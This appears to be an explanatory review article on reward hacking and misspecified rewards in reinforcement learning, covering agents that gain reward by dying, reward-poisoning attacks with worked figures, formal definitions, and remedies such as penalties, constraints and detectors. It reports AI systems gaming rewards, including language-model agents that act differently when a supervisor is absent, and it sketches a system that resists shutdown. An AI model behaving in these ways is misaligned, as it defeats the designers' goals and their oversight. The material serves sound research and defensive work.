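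The researchers then calculated the best policy under each final reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as much as possible. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. So 16 of the 30 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that failed this check in at least one layout. In those layouts, even an algorithm that optimised the reward perfectly would not have kept the agent fed as much as possible.

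One participant set the reward at −1 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it was hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 when it was thirsty but not hungry, and 1 when it was neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number seems sensible by itself.

By a rough calculation, an agent earns more by staying at the water than by making trips for food. If it keeps drinking, it earns about 0.3 a step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the participants' two grids. On a lucky trip, the agent earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, then 1 a step for about ten steps of eating before it gets thirsty, and loses 1 on each of the nine steps back. That comes to 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. On an unlucky trip, the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food and earns even less. If hunger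 could kill in this world, the agent would starve beside the water with a good return, as the creature did in the river.

While they worked, 83% of participants commented on how good or bad each situation was and mistakenly chose rewards to match. Only 30% mentioned the total reward over time, which the agent learns to maximise. Almost all (97%) added rewards beyond the simple one for being fed, although every available algorithm could have learned from that reward alone.

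Booth and colleagues also report that, of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easier layout, 15 (68%) overfitted their rewards. One participant tried a reward that led to about 28 fed steps per episode with a deep Q-network, then settled on another that led to fewer than one.

This figure is weaker evidence than the 53%. The researchers counted a participant as overfitting if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward the participant had discarded averaged four more fed steps per 200-step episode than their final choice. The test didn't use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it can't show whether someone had tuned a reward too closely to one method or simply chosen a poor reward.

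The study covers one small task, and an hour is much less time than most designers have. But four numbers are much easier to get right than a reward for driving a car.

### Do agents in well-known anecdotes gain by crashing?

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories from across machine learning about agents that found strange ways to score, including 16 newly documented accounts from the scientists involved. None of the 26 is about an agent that gained by dying, crashing or ending an episode.

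The closest example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, expecting it to learn to win the race. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three of them each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. However, its points came from the targets and not from the crashes, which evidently lowered its score too little to matter.

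In some of the other stories, agents earned more reward by prolonging the episode. In StarCraft II battles, a team of agents earned reward for damaging enemies, including enemies whose shields grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of killing the enemy.

Walking tasks for simulated humanoid robots often end the episode when the robot's body drops too low. Dharna and colleagues explain that a fallen robot would otherwise thrash about on the ground, collecting penalties for the energy it uses. The rule makes learning easier, but it also lets a robot escape the penalties by falling. In 2024, Batra and colleagues removed the rule to see what other ways of moving their algorithm would find when a fall didn't end the episode. The robot fell over immediately and learned to push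 itself along with its hips, barely touching the ground with its feet.

The collection contains no early deaths, but we can't use it to judge how common they are. Dharna and colleagues chose stories for their interest, and researchers are more likely to remember and pass on a strange trick than an agent that just kept dying.

### When someone alters the reward on purpose

In all of these cases, the designers meant well. An attacker can create the same faults deliberately through reward poisoning, altering the rewards an agent learns from without changing its environment. Chen and colleagues did much the same to their own agents in Eden.

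The attacker's power depends on how many rewards they can change and by how much. After a successful attack, the altered return is the sum of the rewards the learner receives. The original return is what the same behaviour would have earned without the attack. The agent learns to raise the altered return, which is also the one shown on the training chart, and the designer may have no record of the original.

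Suppose the reckless policy from the earlier example earns 1.5 per step instead of 3, while the careful policy earns 1. Without discounting, the careful policy now has the higher return, so an agent has no reason to be reckless. The table shows two ways an attacker could change that.

| | Careful policy | Reckless policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifetime | 100 steps | 50 steps |
| Original return | 100 | 75 |
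| Altered return if the attacker adds 0.6 to each reckless step | 100 | 105 |
| Altered return if the attacker adds 0.2 to each reckless step and takes 0.2 from each careful one | 80 | 85 |

Under either attack, when an agent switches from the careful policy to the reckless one, its return rises by 5, but its lifetime halves and its return under the original rewards falls by a quarter. An attacker who only adds to the reckless policy's rewards must add more than 0.5 per step, while changing both policies' rewards requires changes of only about 0.17 per step.

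An attacker who can alter only some of the rewards has to change each one by more. To add an average of 0.6 per step by altering one reckless step in ten, the attacker would have to add 6 each time. A learner that averages over many episodes would end up with the same preference for the reckless policy, but rewards of 7.5 would be easy to spot in a task where genuine rewards never exceed 1.5.

A designer who knows that genuine rewards always lie between 0 and 1.5 can defend against this by clipping anything outside that range to the nearest limit. The attacker then can't raise the reckless policy's rewards, which are already at the maximum, and can only give it the higher return by lowering the careful policy's rewards. Even if the attacker cut every reward they changed to zero, they would have to change more than a quarter of the careful policy's rewards.

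Clipping works only if the designer knows the right range, and a range that is too narrow can cause the same harm as an attack. Knox's slides illustrate this danger with a car that receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1,000,000 for a collision. Without clipping, driving is better than staying parked, which earns 0, only if fewer than about one trip in a million ends in a crash. If the software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the reward for a collision becomes −1, and driving is better than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than half of its trips.

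## What does the gap between return and survival show about proxy objectives?

Clipping a collision penalty can make driving score better than staying parked, although the driving is no safer than before. Researchers define reward hacking by disagreements of this kind between a reward and what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. In symbols, with J for expected return, there must be two policies π and π′ such that

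J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Suppose a proxy gives a reward of 1 for each pig an agent kills, and the true objective is a long life. A cautious agent hunts only when it is hungry, kills a pig every 30 steps and lives for 600 steps. A relentless one hunts all the time, even near wolves, kills a pig every 10 steps and lives for 300. The proxy is hackable because it gives the relentless agent the higher score, 30 to 20, even though that agent dies sooner.

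But training may never lead from one policy to the other. If an idle agent learns to hunt when it is hungry, its proxy return and its lifetime both rise under the same reward. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Proxy rewards are very often hackable, meaning that a change in policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. A policy's expected return depends on how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If two rewards value those visits differently, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one return and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies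 are considered.

Other unhackable proxies exist when the agent has a limited list of policies. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for the true return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the alternative definition, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy. If relentless hunting is the best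 policy under the pig reward, the reward would be hackable relative to an agent that lives for 600 steps, but not relative to one that lives for 200.

### How bad can the result be?

Skalse's definition of hackability compares only the order of returns, so a proxy that shortens an agent's life by one step and a proxy that kills it immediately can both be hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises a similar problem with the word "suboptimal", since an agent that falls short of the best policy may still do more good than harm.

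They measure harm against two reference values. The baseline value, V₀, is what the designer gets if no agent is deployed. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is what the designer would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, which usually means losing the benefits of past human work. For any η between 0 and 1, an agent's performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V⊥)

In the small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scores 7 does some harm, like a robot that knocks over a vase. An agent that scores 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic, because it destroys half the value the designer would have had without it.

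In a survival game, an agent that does nothing is the closest baseline to deploying no agent. A misled agent in DayAndNight probably can't do worse than this baseline, because nothing there attacks it. A misled self-driving car can do much worse than a safely parked one, because a crash may kill someone. A reward that overvalues activity may be hackable in both settings, but it is far more dangerous on the road.

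### Do more capable agents do more damage?

In an early experiment, more capable agents often, though not always, scored higher on a faulty proxy reward and lower on the true objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine such proxies in four simulated settings: traffic control, COVID response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, and in some tests also by training them for longer, allowing more precise actions or providing better observations.

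The true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five, it fell suddenly as the networks grew, because the larger ones had found a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten the average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but kept the car's passengers from ever finishing their commute.

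A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward did little to prevent agents from exploiting the difference between them. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the two were still positively correlated when the exploitation began.

Two of the proxies concerned survival in Riverraid, where the agent flies a plane. In one test, the true reward was for staying alive and flying smoothly, but the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. With more training, the true reward rose and then fell. In the other, the proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks survived much longer, and they scored more because they passed more checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which let them keep collecting the survival reward.

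Pan and colleagues describe no case where a more capable agent died sooner, so their results support a general worry about proxy objectives more than the specific worry that a dense reward can shorten an agent's life.

### Why the true return can rise before it falls

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of how this happens with agents.

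Suppose, for example, that an agent that can't die divides its time between drinking, hunting and wandering. The proxy gives 3 for each step of drinking and 2 for each step of hunting. The true reward is 1 for drinking and 2 for hunting, and wandering earns nothing under either. The possible divisions of its time form a triangle with one activity at each corner. Training moves the agent across the triangle in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest.

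| Stage | Drinking | Hunting | Wandering | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1 |
| Agent stops wandering | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| End of training | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 1 |

At first the agent replaces wandering with more useful activities, which raises both the proxy reward and the true reward. Once it stops wandering, it is at the edge of the triangle, where it can raise the proxy reward only by replacing hunting with drinking. It does so and loses its entire gain in true reward.

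In a larger problem, the triangle becomes a shape with many flat sides. Each time training reaches a new side, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true return. The risk is smaller when the angle between the two rewards is small. In this example the angle is about 49°, measured within the plane of the triangle.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory with randomly generated rewards in several kinds of small environment, including grids and a walk along a cliff. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The effect was milder for short-sighted agents. This is consistent with the finding that such agents accept danger more readily, because Karwowski and colleagues also applied the agent's discount factor to the true reward. The designer in the hazard example, by contrast, wanted a long life, with no discounting.

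The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer estimates the largest plausible angle, θ, between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training when the proxy return gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate. In the triangle, this rate drops to 33% of its maximum once the agent stops wandering. A designer who assumed an angle of 49° would have a threshold of 76%, so training would stop there and the agent would keep its true reward of 1.4.

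In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return. But it stops training as soon as any plausible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. As a result, agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world. The rule is also not guaranteed to work if the designer underestimates the angle.

### Does Eden fit the pattern?

Eden's results fit this pattern poorly. Lifetimes began to fall after only a few episodes, with no reported period of improvement. In Karwowski and colleagues' account, the true return must rise at first if the angle is less than 90°, the agent starts with some chance of taking every action, and training roughly follows the steepest path.

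An immediate fall would therefore suggest that the altered reward worked against survival from the start, or that training didn't follow such a path. Alternatively, lifetimes may have improved briefly during those first few episodes.

Goodhart's law describes a true return that falls while the proxy return keeps rising, but Chen and colleagues report that total reward fell slightly. The law could apply only if the agents' discounted return rose at the same time, which is possible but unknown.

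### Treating means as ends

Hunting and drinking are means to a long life, but rewarding them treats them as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight mistake of this kind can produce the worst possible behaviour.

Their example has three states. The agent spends a long time in a common state with reward 0 before it reaches an intermediate state with reward −1. It can stay there or move on to a goal with a large reward, and from the goal it returns to the common state.

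Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent takes 100 steps on average to leave the common state. An agent that keeps cycling through the states earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer, to encourage progress, sets the reward for the intermediate state to 5 instead of −1. Cycling now earns about 1.03 per step, but standing still in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy under this proxy is to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

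The problem arises in this world because the agent can't visit the most rewarding state often and can remain in a state that is useful only as a way of getting there. The researchers prove their result only for this example, but they expect the same problem in any world with both features.

Hand-written dense rewards are one common source of the mistake of rewarding a step toward a goal as if it were the goal. Rewards learned from human choices can contain it too, because people often prefer a situation for what they expect to follow. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

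#### Do rewards for hunting and drinking make this mistake?

If the true reward is 1 for every step alive, the argument doesn't directly apply, because every living state gives the same reward. Staying in one place does no harm unless it kills the agent.

The creature in the river failed for a different reason. It got the same reward for every drink, although a drink prolongs its life only when it needs water. A reward based on the creature's expected remaining lifespan in each state would have fallen as its food ran out. The designer misjudged the value of drinking, which is a worse mistake than counting that value twice.

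The argument fits better if we treat eating a meal as the goal. An agent in Eden can't eat often, because it first has to find and kill a pig. Being near a pig is useful but provides no food. If a designer rewarded the agent for every step it spent near a pig, the agent might follow pigs around until it starved.

### Is survival a sound objective?

A designer could avoid rewarding the means of survival by deriving the reward from survival itself. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) defines the reward for each step as the logarithm of the probability of surviving it. The probability of surviving many steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which a reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. The reward is 0 if survival is certain, about −0.01 if its probability is 99%, and about −0.69 if it is 50%.

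Yoshida tested the reward on a grid of nine squares with one food object and one poisonous object. The agent's battery lost 1% of its capacity per step, and food restored 5%. Survival was most likely when the battery was at 60%, so eating more than necessary lowered the reward. Agents that acted at random couldn't live longer than 25 steps. Agents lived longer as they learned, and in tests the median trained agent ate no poison.

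This reward works less well when episodes stop at death, because its derivation adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps. Over 100 steps, the careful agent from the hazard example, with a 1% chance of dying at each step, would score about −1.0, and the reckless one, with a 2% chance, about −2.0. But if the sum stops when the agent dies, the reckless agent receives a higher penalty per step for half as long on average. Its expected return is then −1.010, against −1.005 for the careful agent, so the reward barely distinguishes them. Discounting restores much of the difference. With Yoshida's discount factor of 0.95, the careful agent scores about −0.17 and the reckless one about −0.29.

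The reward also requires someone to know the probability of surviving each step. Yoshida suggests that evolution could supply it.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulated evolution to see what rewards it would produce. Each agent inherited two numbers from its parent, with small random changes. One set its reward for eating and the other its reward for movement. Agents learned with PPO during their lives, died of hunger or old age, and were more likely to have offspring when they had more energy.

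The rewards started close to zero. After 300 to 400 generations, nearly all agents in all five runs had a positive reward for food. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three runs, which makes sense because movement uses energy. In the other two, it became strongly positive. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the positive reward may help newborn agents explore before they have learned to find food, although it can make experienced ones waste energy.

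In a smaller world, where food was much easier to find, agents lived far longer, but their rewards evolved very little. The researchers think almost any reward was good enough there.

The agents' rewards depended only on food and movement, so this experiment couldn't produce a reward for survival itself. A reward spread if the agents that inherited it left more offspring, so selection favored long life only when it helped agents reproduce.

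Survival is only a means to an end for most machines too. Marklund and colleagues, in their paper on means and ends, quote Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". A coffee robot rewarded for survival might stay safe and fetch nothing, much like the halted plane in Riverraid.

They also describe how a system could come to treat staying on as a goal in itself. Suppose people want the system to shut down, but it is mistakenly rewarded for each step it takes towards shutting down. It could then earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

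Survival is a sound objective in Eden because the point of the game is to live long. The designer of a self-driving car, however, wants trips that end safely, and a longer episode could just mean the car is stuck in traffic.

### Language models that learned to drown

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found the step-penalty fault in language models. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017, into text and trained models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on some of these worlds. In Island Navigation, the agent loses 1 point per step and has to reach a goal without walking into the water. The episode ends when the agent enters the water or reaches the goal.

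The models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, the agent collects the fewest penalties in the attempt where it drowns soonest, so training makes early drowning more likely. Çağatan and Zhao think the models also mistook the water for the goal, probably because both end the episode.

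Training reward rose slightly and then levelled off at a poor score. The agents gained reward by dying sooner, more clearly than in Eden, and the researchers confirmed this by inspecting individual episodes.

Drowning was a local optimum, as crashing into the rock probably was for the AI wolf. In one training run, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but this didn't happen consistently. Larger commercial models, such as GPT-5-mini, nearly solved the task without training on it. The fault seems to affect agents that are too weak to find the goal.

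Greater capability also helped in Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the shortcut as unsafe either way. After training, the hidden score was near zero for the smallest models and about 25 for the largest. However, the largest models' visible reward was about 40, so they were still taking the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Pan and colleagues found the opposite trend in traffic control, where larger networks did worse on the true objective.

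Using larger models didn't help in Boat Race, where the agent should complete laps of a track but earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one tile. Their visible reward rose to about 22, while their hidden score, which measures progress round the track, ended near 0 out of a possible 50. Çağatan and Zhao also tried assigning credit to individual steps, but this made no difference in the two worlds where they tested it, Island Navigation and Absent Supervisor.

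Some tests labelled reward hacking don't meet Skalse's definition. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version of Boat Race where going the right way earns a visible reward of 10 and a hidden reward of 20. The policy it calls hacking earns a visible −5 and a hidden −10. Both rewards rank the two policies in the same order, so an agent gains nothing by choosing the bad one. Another of the paper's environments is closer to the cases of short-sighted learning, because an item there gives an immediate reward of 5 but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random.

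### Is a short answer a short life?

Developers often penalise language models for long answers, which can reward stopping early. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to answers that exceed the length limit and treats them as worse than wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that is more likely to hit the limit than to find the answer would score higher on average by giving a wrong answer immediately. The paper introduced the penalty because about 10% of the model's outputs were very long and repetitive.

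The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a length penalty harmed a model that generates search queries. Under a fixed penalty, the model went through a phase of answering directly with little visible reasoning. As training continued, it lost its reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its queries relevant to the input.

These cases resemble early death only in how the rewards add up. A language model that stops writing ends its run but remains available for the next task. In Eden the aim is a longer life, whereas a short answer is better than a long one if both are right. The RecGPT report notes that a short answer may mean that the request was simple or that the model guessed. Of the language-model cases here, only Island Navigation ends in something like death.

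Some training methods take account of how a run ended. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding agent, describes a length penalty that applies only if the agent completes its task successfully. The agent can use N tokens, or pieces of text, without penalty. If it uses a larger number, n, its reward is

1 − α ln(n/N)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.1, a solution twice as long as the free allowance scores 0.93. It would have to be about 22,000 times as long to score 0, so if failure also scores 0, the agent has practically no reason to give up. An agent that solves the task but runs out of time or space receives 0.5, which separates a run that was cut off from one that failed.

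## How can the fault be detected and corrected?

To detect a fault like Eden's, a designer has to record how long agents live and how they die, as well as how much reward they earn. This takes little extra work, because the environment already has to determine when an agent dies.

### What to record besides return

Suppose training moves an agent from the careful policy in the earlier hazard example to the reckless one. The agent earns reward for eating and for killing prey, and it can starve or be killed by wolves. The table gives invented figures for this case.

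| Record | Careful policy | Reckless policy |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 100 | 150 |
| Lifetime | 100 steps | 50 steps |
| Per-step reward | 1 | 3 |
| Return from eating | 80 | 20 |
| Return from killing prey | 20 | 130 |
| Deaths from hunger per 1,000 steps | 8 | 6 |
| Deaths from wolves per 1,000 steps | 2 | 14 |
| Episodes that end in death | 100% | 100% |

The agent's shorter lifetime reveals the fault, while the return suggests that training is going well and the share of episodes that end in death doesn't change. The separate reward components point to the fault's source by showing that the reward for killing prey more than makes up for the lost reward for eating. The causes of death show that the extra danger comes from wolves.

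Death rates per step are more useful than each cause's share of deaths. Here, hunger's share falls from 80% to 30% mostly because wolves kill more often.

Death rates also work when a time limit cuts episodes short. If every episode stops after 20 steps, the mean lengths are 18.2 steps for the careful policy and 16.6 for the reckless one, so the two look similar. Dividing deaths by total steps still gives 1% and 2% per step. The designer needs about 17 deaths under each policy for a doubled rate to be two standard errors from no difference.

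### Is the reward wrong, or did learning fail?

A control experiment can show whether the agent is getting better at earning a bad reward or just getting worse at everything, which these records can't do. The designer saves the agent's policy at intervals during training, then runs each saved policy with learning switched off and logs what happens. The designer uses the same log to calculate the return under both the intact reward and the altered one, with the discount factor from training.

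The table applies this, without discounting, to the earlier example of an attacker who adds 0.6 to each reckless step. The last row describes an agent that has lost the ability to hunt.

| Saved policy | Lifetime | Intact return | Altered return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, before training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reckless, after training | 50 | 75 | 105 |
| Forgetful, after training | 50 | 40 | 40 |

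If the return under the altered reward rises while the return under the intact reward falls, the algorithm is working and the alteration is causing the problem. If both returns fall, learning has failed. If both rise while the agent's lifetime shortens, the intact reward has the same fault.

The designer should also train agents on the intact reward and score them under the altered one. If these agents earn more than 105, the reckless policy isn't the best way to earn the altered reward. The designer should train several times on each reward, because a single PPO run can go wrong by chance.

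If the reward causes the problem, an alive bonus or a reward for the state after death may correct it. Potential-based shaping helps only if the problem comes from the shaping.

### Checks before training

Designers can find some faults before training by writing down a few possible lives, calculating their returns and checking that the returns rank them correctly, as Knox and colleagues did when they compared crashed cars with parked ones. For a survival game, the list should include an idle life, an immediate death, a short life with plenty of reward and a long life with little. The calculation has to use the training discount factor, because discounting can change the order, as it did for the creature's four behaviours on the line of squares.

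The designer can also calculate how large a penalty for death has to be. Suppose a task lasts at most 100 steps. A careful policy always survives and earns 100, while a reckless one always dies at step 50 after earning 150. Without discounting, the careful policy has the higher return if the penalty exceeds 50.

More generally, the penalty has to exceed

(reckless return − careful return) / (reckless chance of death − careful chance of death)

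where the returns leave out the penalty. If both policies are certain to die eventually, the denominator is zero and no penalty is large enough, as in the original hazard example.

A time limit changes this. With hazards of 1% and 2% per step and a limit of 100 steps, the careful policy dies in 63% of episodes and earns 63 on average. The reckless one dies in 87% and earns 130, so the penalty for dying has to exceed about 286 for the careful policy to score higher.

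Too large a penalty for death can make an agent avoid the task altogether. Suppose the agent can stay in a shelter for a return of 0, or attempt a task that earns a reward of 100 if it succeeds and a penalty of P if it dies, with no other outcome. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above P/(100 + P), which is 33% for a penalty of 50 and 74% for a penalty of 286. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time early in training would keep trying under the smaller penalty, but under the larger one it would stay in the shelter and get no practice.

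One solution is to raise the penalty gradually as the agent improves. Another is to make the training world easier. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues did this in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for agents that had to learn in one continuous life with only sparse rewards. In a hunting task, they added docile deer that walked towards the agent. Once the agent had caught these, only deer that ran away were left. They report that agents trained with this kind of help did better when tested in the original world, without the docile deer.

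In Eden, slow pigs could serve the same purpose as the docile deer and might make a dense reward unnecessary. But an easier world wouldn't correct a sparse reward that was wrong.

### Limiting deaths instead of pricing them

With a fixed penalty, the designer sets the price of a death, and the number of deaths depends on how much reward the agent can gain by taking risks. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on deaths, and training adjusts the price to meet it. The goal is to maximise the expected return J_reward while keeping the expected cost J_cost at or below a limit d. A common method trains the agent on

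J_reward − λ(J_cost − d)

and raises the multiplier λ (lambda) while the cost is above the limit, then lowers it when the cost falls below.

In the 100-step task, a designer might allow deaths in at most 70% of episodes. The reckless policy exceeds this limit, so the penalty λ rises until it passes 286 and the careful policy becomes the better choice. If an attacker then doubled the reckless policy's rewards, the penalty would have to be about 843. An adjustable penalty would keep rising toward that level, while a penalty fixed at 300 would be too low.

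If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising and has the same effect as an excessive penalty. Even when the limit is achievable, this method meets it only on average and only after training, so the agent may die often while it learns. A hard cap holds in every episode. For example, it can block an action once the agent has used up its allowance.

#### A robot that hid dirt under rugs

Osei (2026) tested a remedy of this kind in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The robot in this gridworld never dies, but its proxy reward deliberately differs from the true reward. The robot has 40 steps to clean four dirty squares on a five-by-five grid. It can vacuum up one load at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug.

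The proxy is a cheap sensor that counts the squares that look clean, starting at 20 and reaching at most 24. The true reward counts loads delivered to the bin. Covering dirt and picking it up both raise the sensor's count by 1, but delivering a load doesn't raise it any further, so the proxy gives the robot no direct reason to deliver one.

Before training, Osei scored two hand-written policies on both rewards across 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt it reached and the other delivered it. Their scores from the sensor were almost the same. Osei then trained two deep Q-networks on a single layout. One learned from the sensor's count with potential-based shaping. The other also received a penalty of 2 for each square it covered and for carrying an undelivered load at the end.

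| Policy | Final sensor count | Loads delivered | Squares covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, covers dirt | 24.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hand-written, delivers dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Trained on the sensor | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained with the penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The penalised robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four loads. The sensor readings alone would have shown no difference between the two trained robots.

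Although Osei calls the method constrained learning, λ stayed at 2 throughout, so the experiment tested a fixed penalty. The penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. These demonstrations were essential, because in an earlier version new experience overwrote them and the robot's deliveries fell back towards zero despite the penalty. Training a robot with demonstrations but no penalty would have shown how much the penalty contributed.

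Osei also proves that, in this world,

rise in sensor count = loads delivered + cost

where the cost is the number of squares covered, plus 1 if the robot is still carrying a load at the end. A hard cap of K on the cost would therefore guarantee that deliveries fall short of the sensor's rise by at most K. Osei didn't test such a cap. A robot that did nothing would also satisfy the guarantee, since all three quantities would be zero.

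The equation reveals two problems in the reported results. Osei writes that the penalised robot no longer abandoned dirt, but its cost was 1 and it covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode carrying a load. Osei also gives a rise of 2 for the unpenalised robot, although a final count of 23 means a rise of 3. That robot may have been carrying a load as well.

Discounting may explain why the penalised robot kept a load. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that comes 14 steps later is discounted to slightly less than the reward of 1 for picking up dirt. A robot can therefore increase its discounted return by picking up a load it will never deliver. The robot also had no information about how many steps were left.

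### Learned fear of fatal states

In 2016, Lipton and colleagues proposed intrinsic fear, a remedy for deep Q-networks that forget what led to past catastrophes. A second network learns to estimate the probability that the agent is within a few steps of a catastrophe, and the agent is penalised in proportion to that estimate. The second network learns from its own store of dangerous states, so it doesn't forget them.

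In the test world Adventure Seeker, the agent earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill, but it falls off and dies if it climbs too far. An ordinary network at first learned to stay on the hill, then collapsed into always climbing. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

The results in Atari games were mixed. Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward and died less often in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they earned more reward while dying about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agents may have earned more reward by risking death than they would have by avoiding it.

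The warning also has to come early enough. In Cart Pole, a warning five steps before the pole fell was too late to save it, so the researchers used 20 steps. They also phased in the penalty, which made training more stable.

Intrinsic fear provably reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. But under a faulty reward, the best policy may be a reckless one that often does. The fear penalty would then have to outweigh the extra reward from recklessness, just as an ordinary penalty for death would.

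### Distrusting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces an action's score when there is disagreement about its value. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value, with mean μ and spread σₘ. Three simulated people also rate the reward, and their ratings have a spread of σₕ. With the settings used in the experiments, the action's score is

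μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

An action with a mean value of 10 scores 10 if both spreads are zero, but only 2.5 if they add up to 3.

Singha tested the method in grids that gave a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 4 for each visit to a trap, though the traps harmed the true objective. In the largest grid, the method cut visits to traps by 93.6% compared with a deep Q-network. But its average reward there was only 1.23, less than it would have received by reaching the goal on the last step, so it must often have missed the goal.

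In the smallest grid, the method raised the true return from −19.8 to −4.0. An agent that wandered for all 40 steps with a penalty of 0.1 per step, without reaching the goal or a trap, would also score −4.0. Singha also reports an observed return of 9.1, which is hard to reconcile with a true return of −4.0 because it suggests that the agent walked straight to the goal.

The simulated people also gave the method an advantage. Singha created their ratings by adding random noise to the true reward, and one person's ratings had five times as much noise at the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement between the ratings revealed where the traps were. The version without these ratings is a fairer test, and it still cut trap visits from about 16 per episode to 4. Training with several estimates took two to three times as much computation.

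The method has two weaknesses that matter for shortened lives. If a faulty reward is consistent, as a hand-written dense reward usually is, the estimates may converge on the wrong value. The formula also raises the scores of uncertain actions, instead of lowering them, when values are negative. An action with a value of −4 and no spread keeps that score, while one with a value of −8 and a total spread of 3 scores −2. Under a step penalty, the agent would prefer the worse and more uncertain action.

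### Detectors and stress tests

Software can also look for signs of reward hacking during training. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. One compares the proxy return with the true return, another checks whether the two rewards still rise and fall together, and others look for unusual actions or scores. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. The detectors caught 81.7% of those cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

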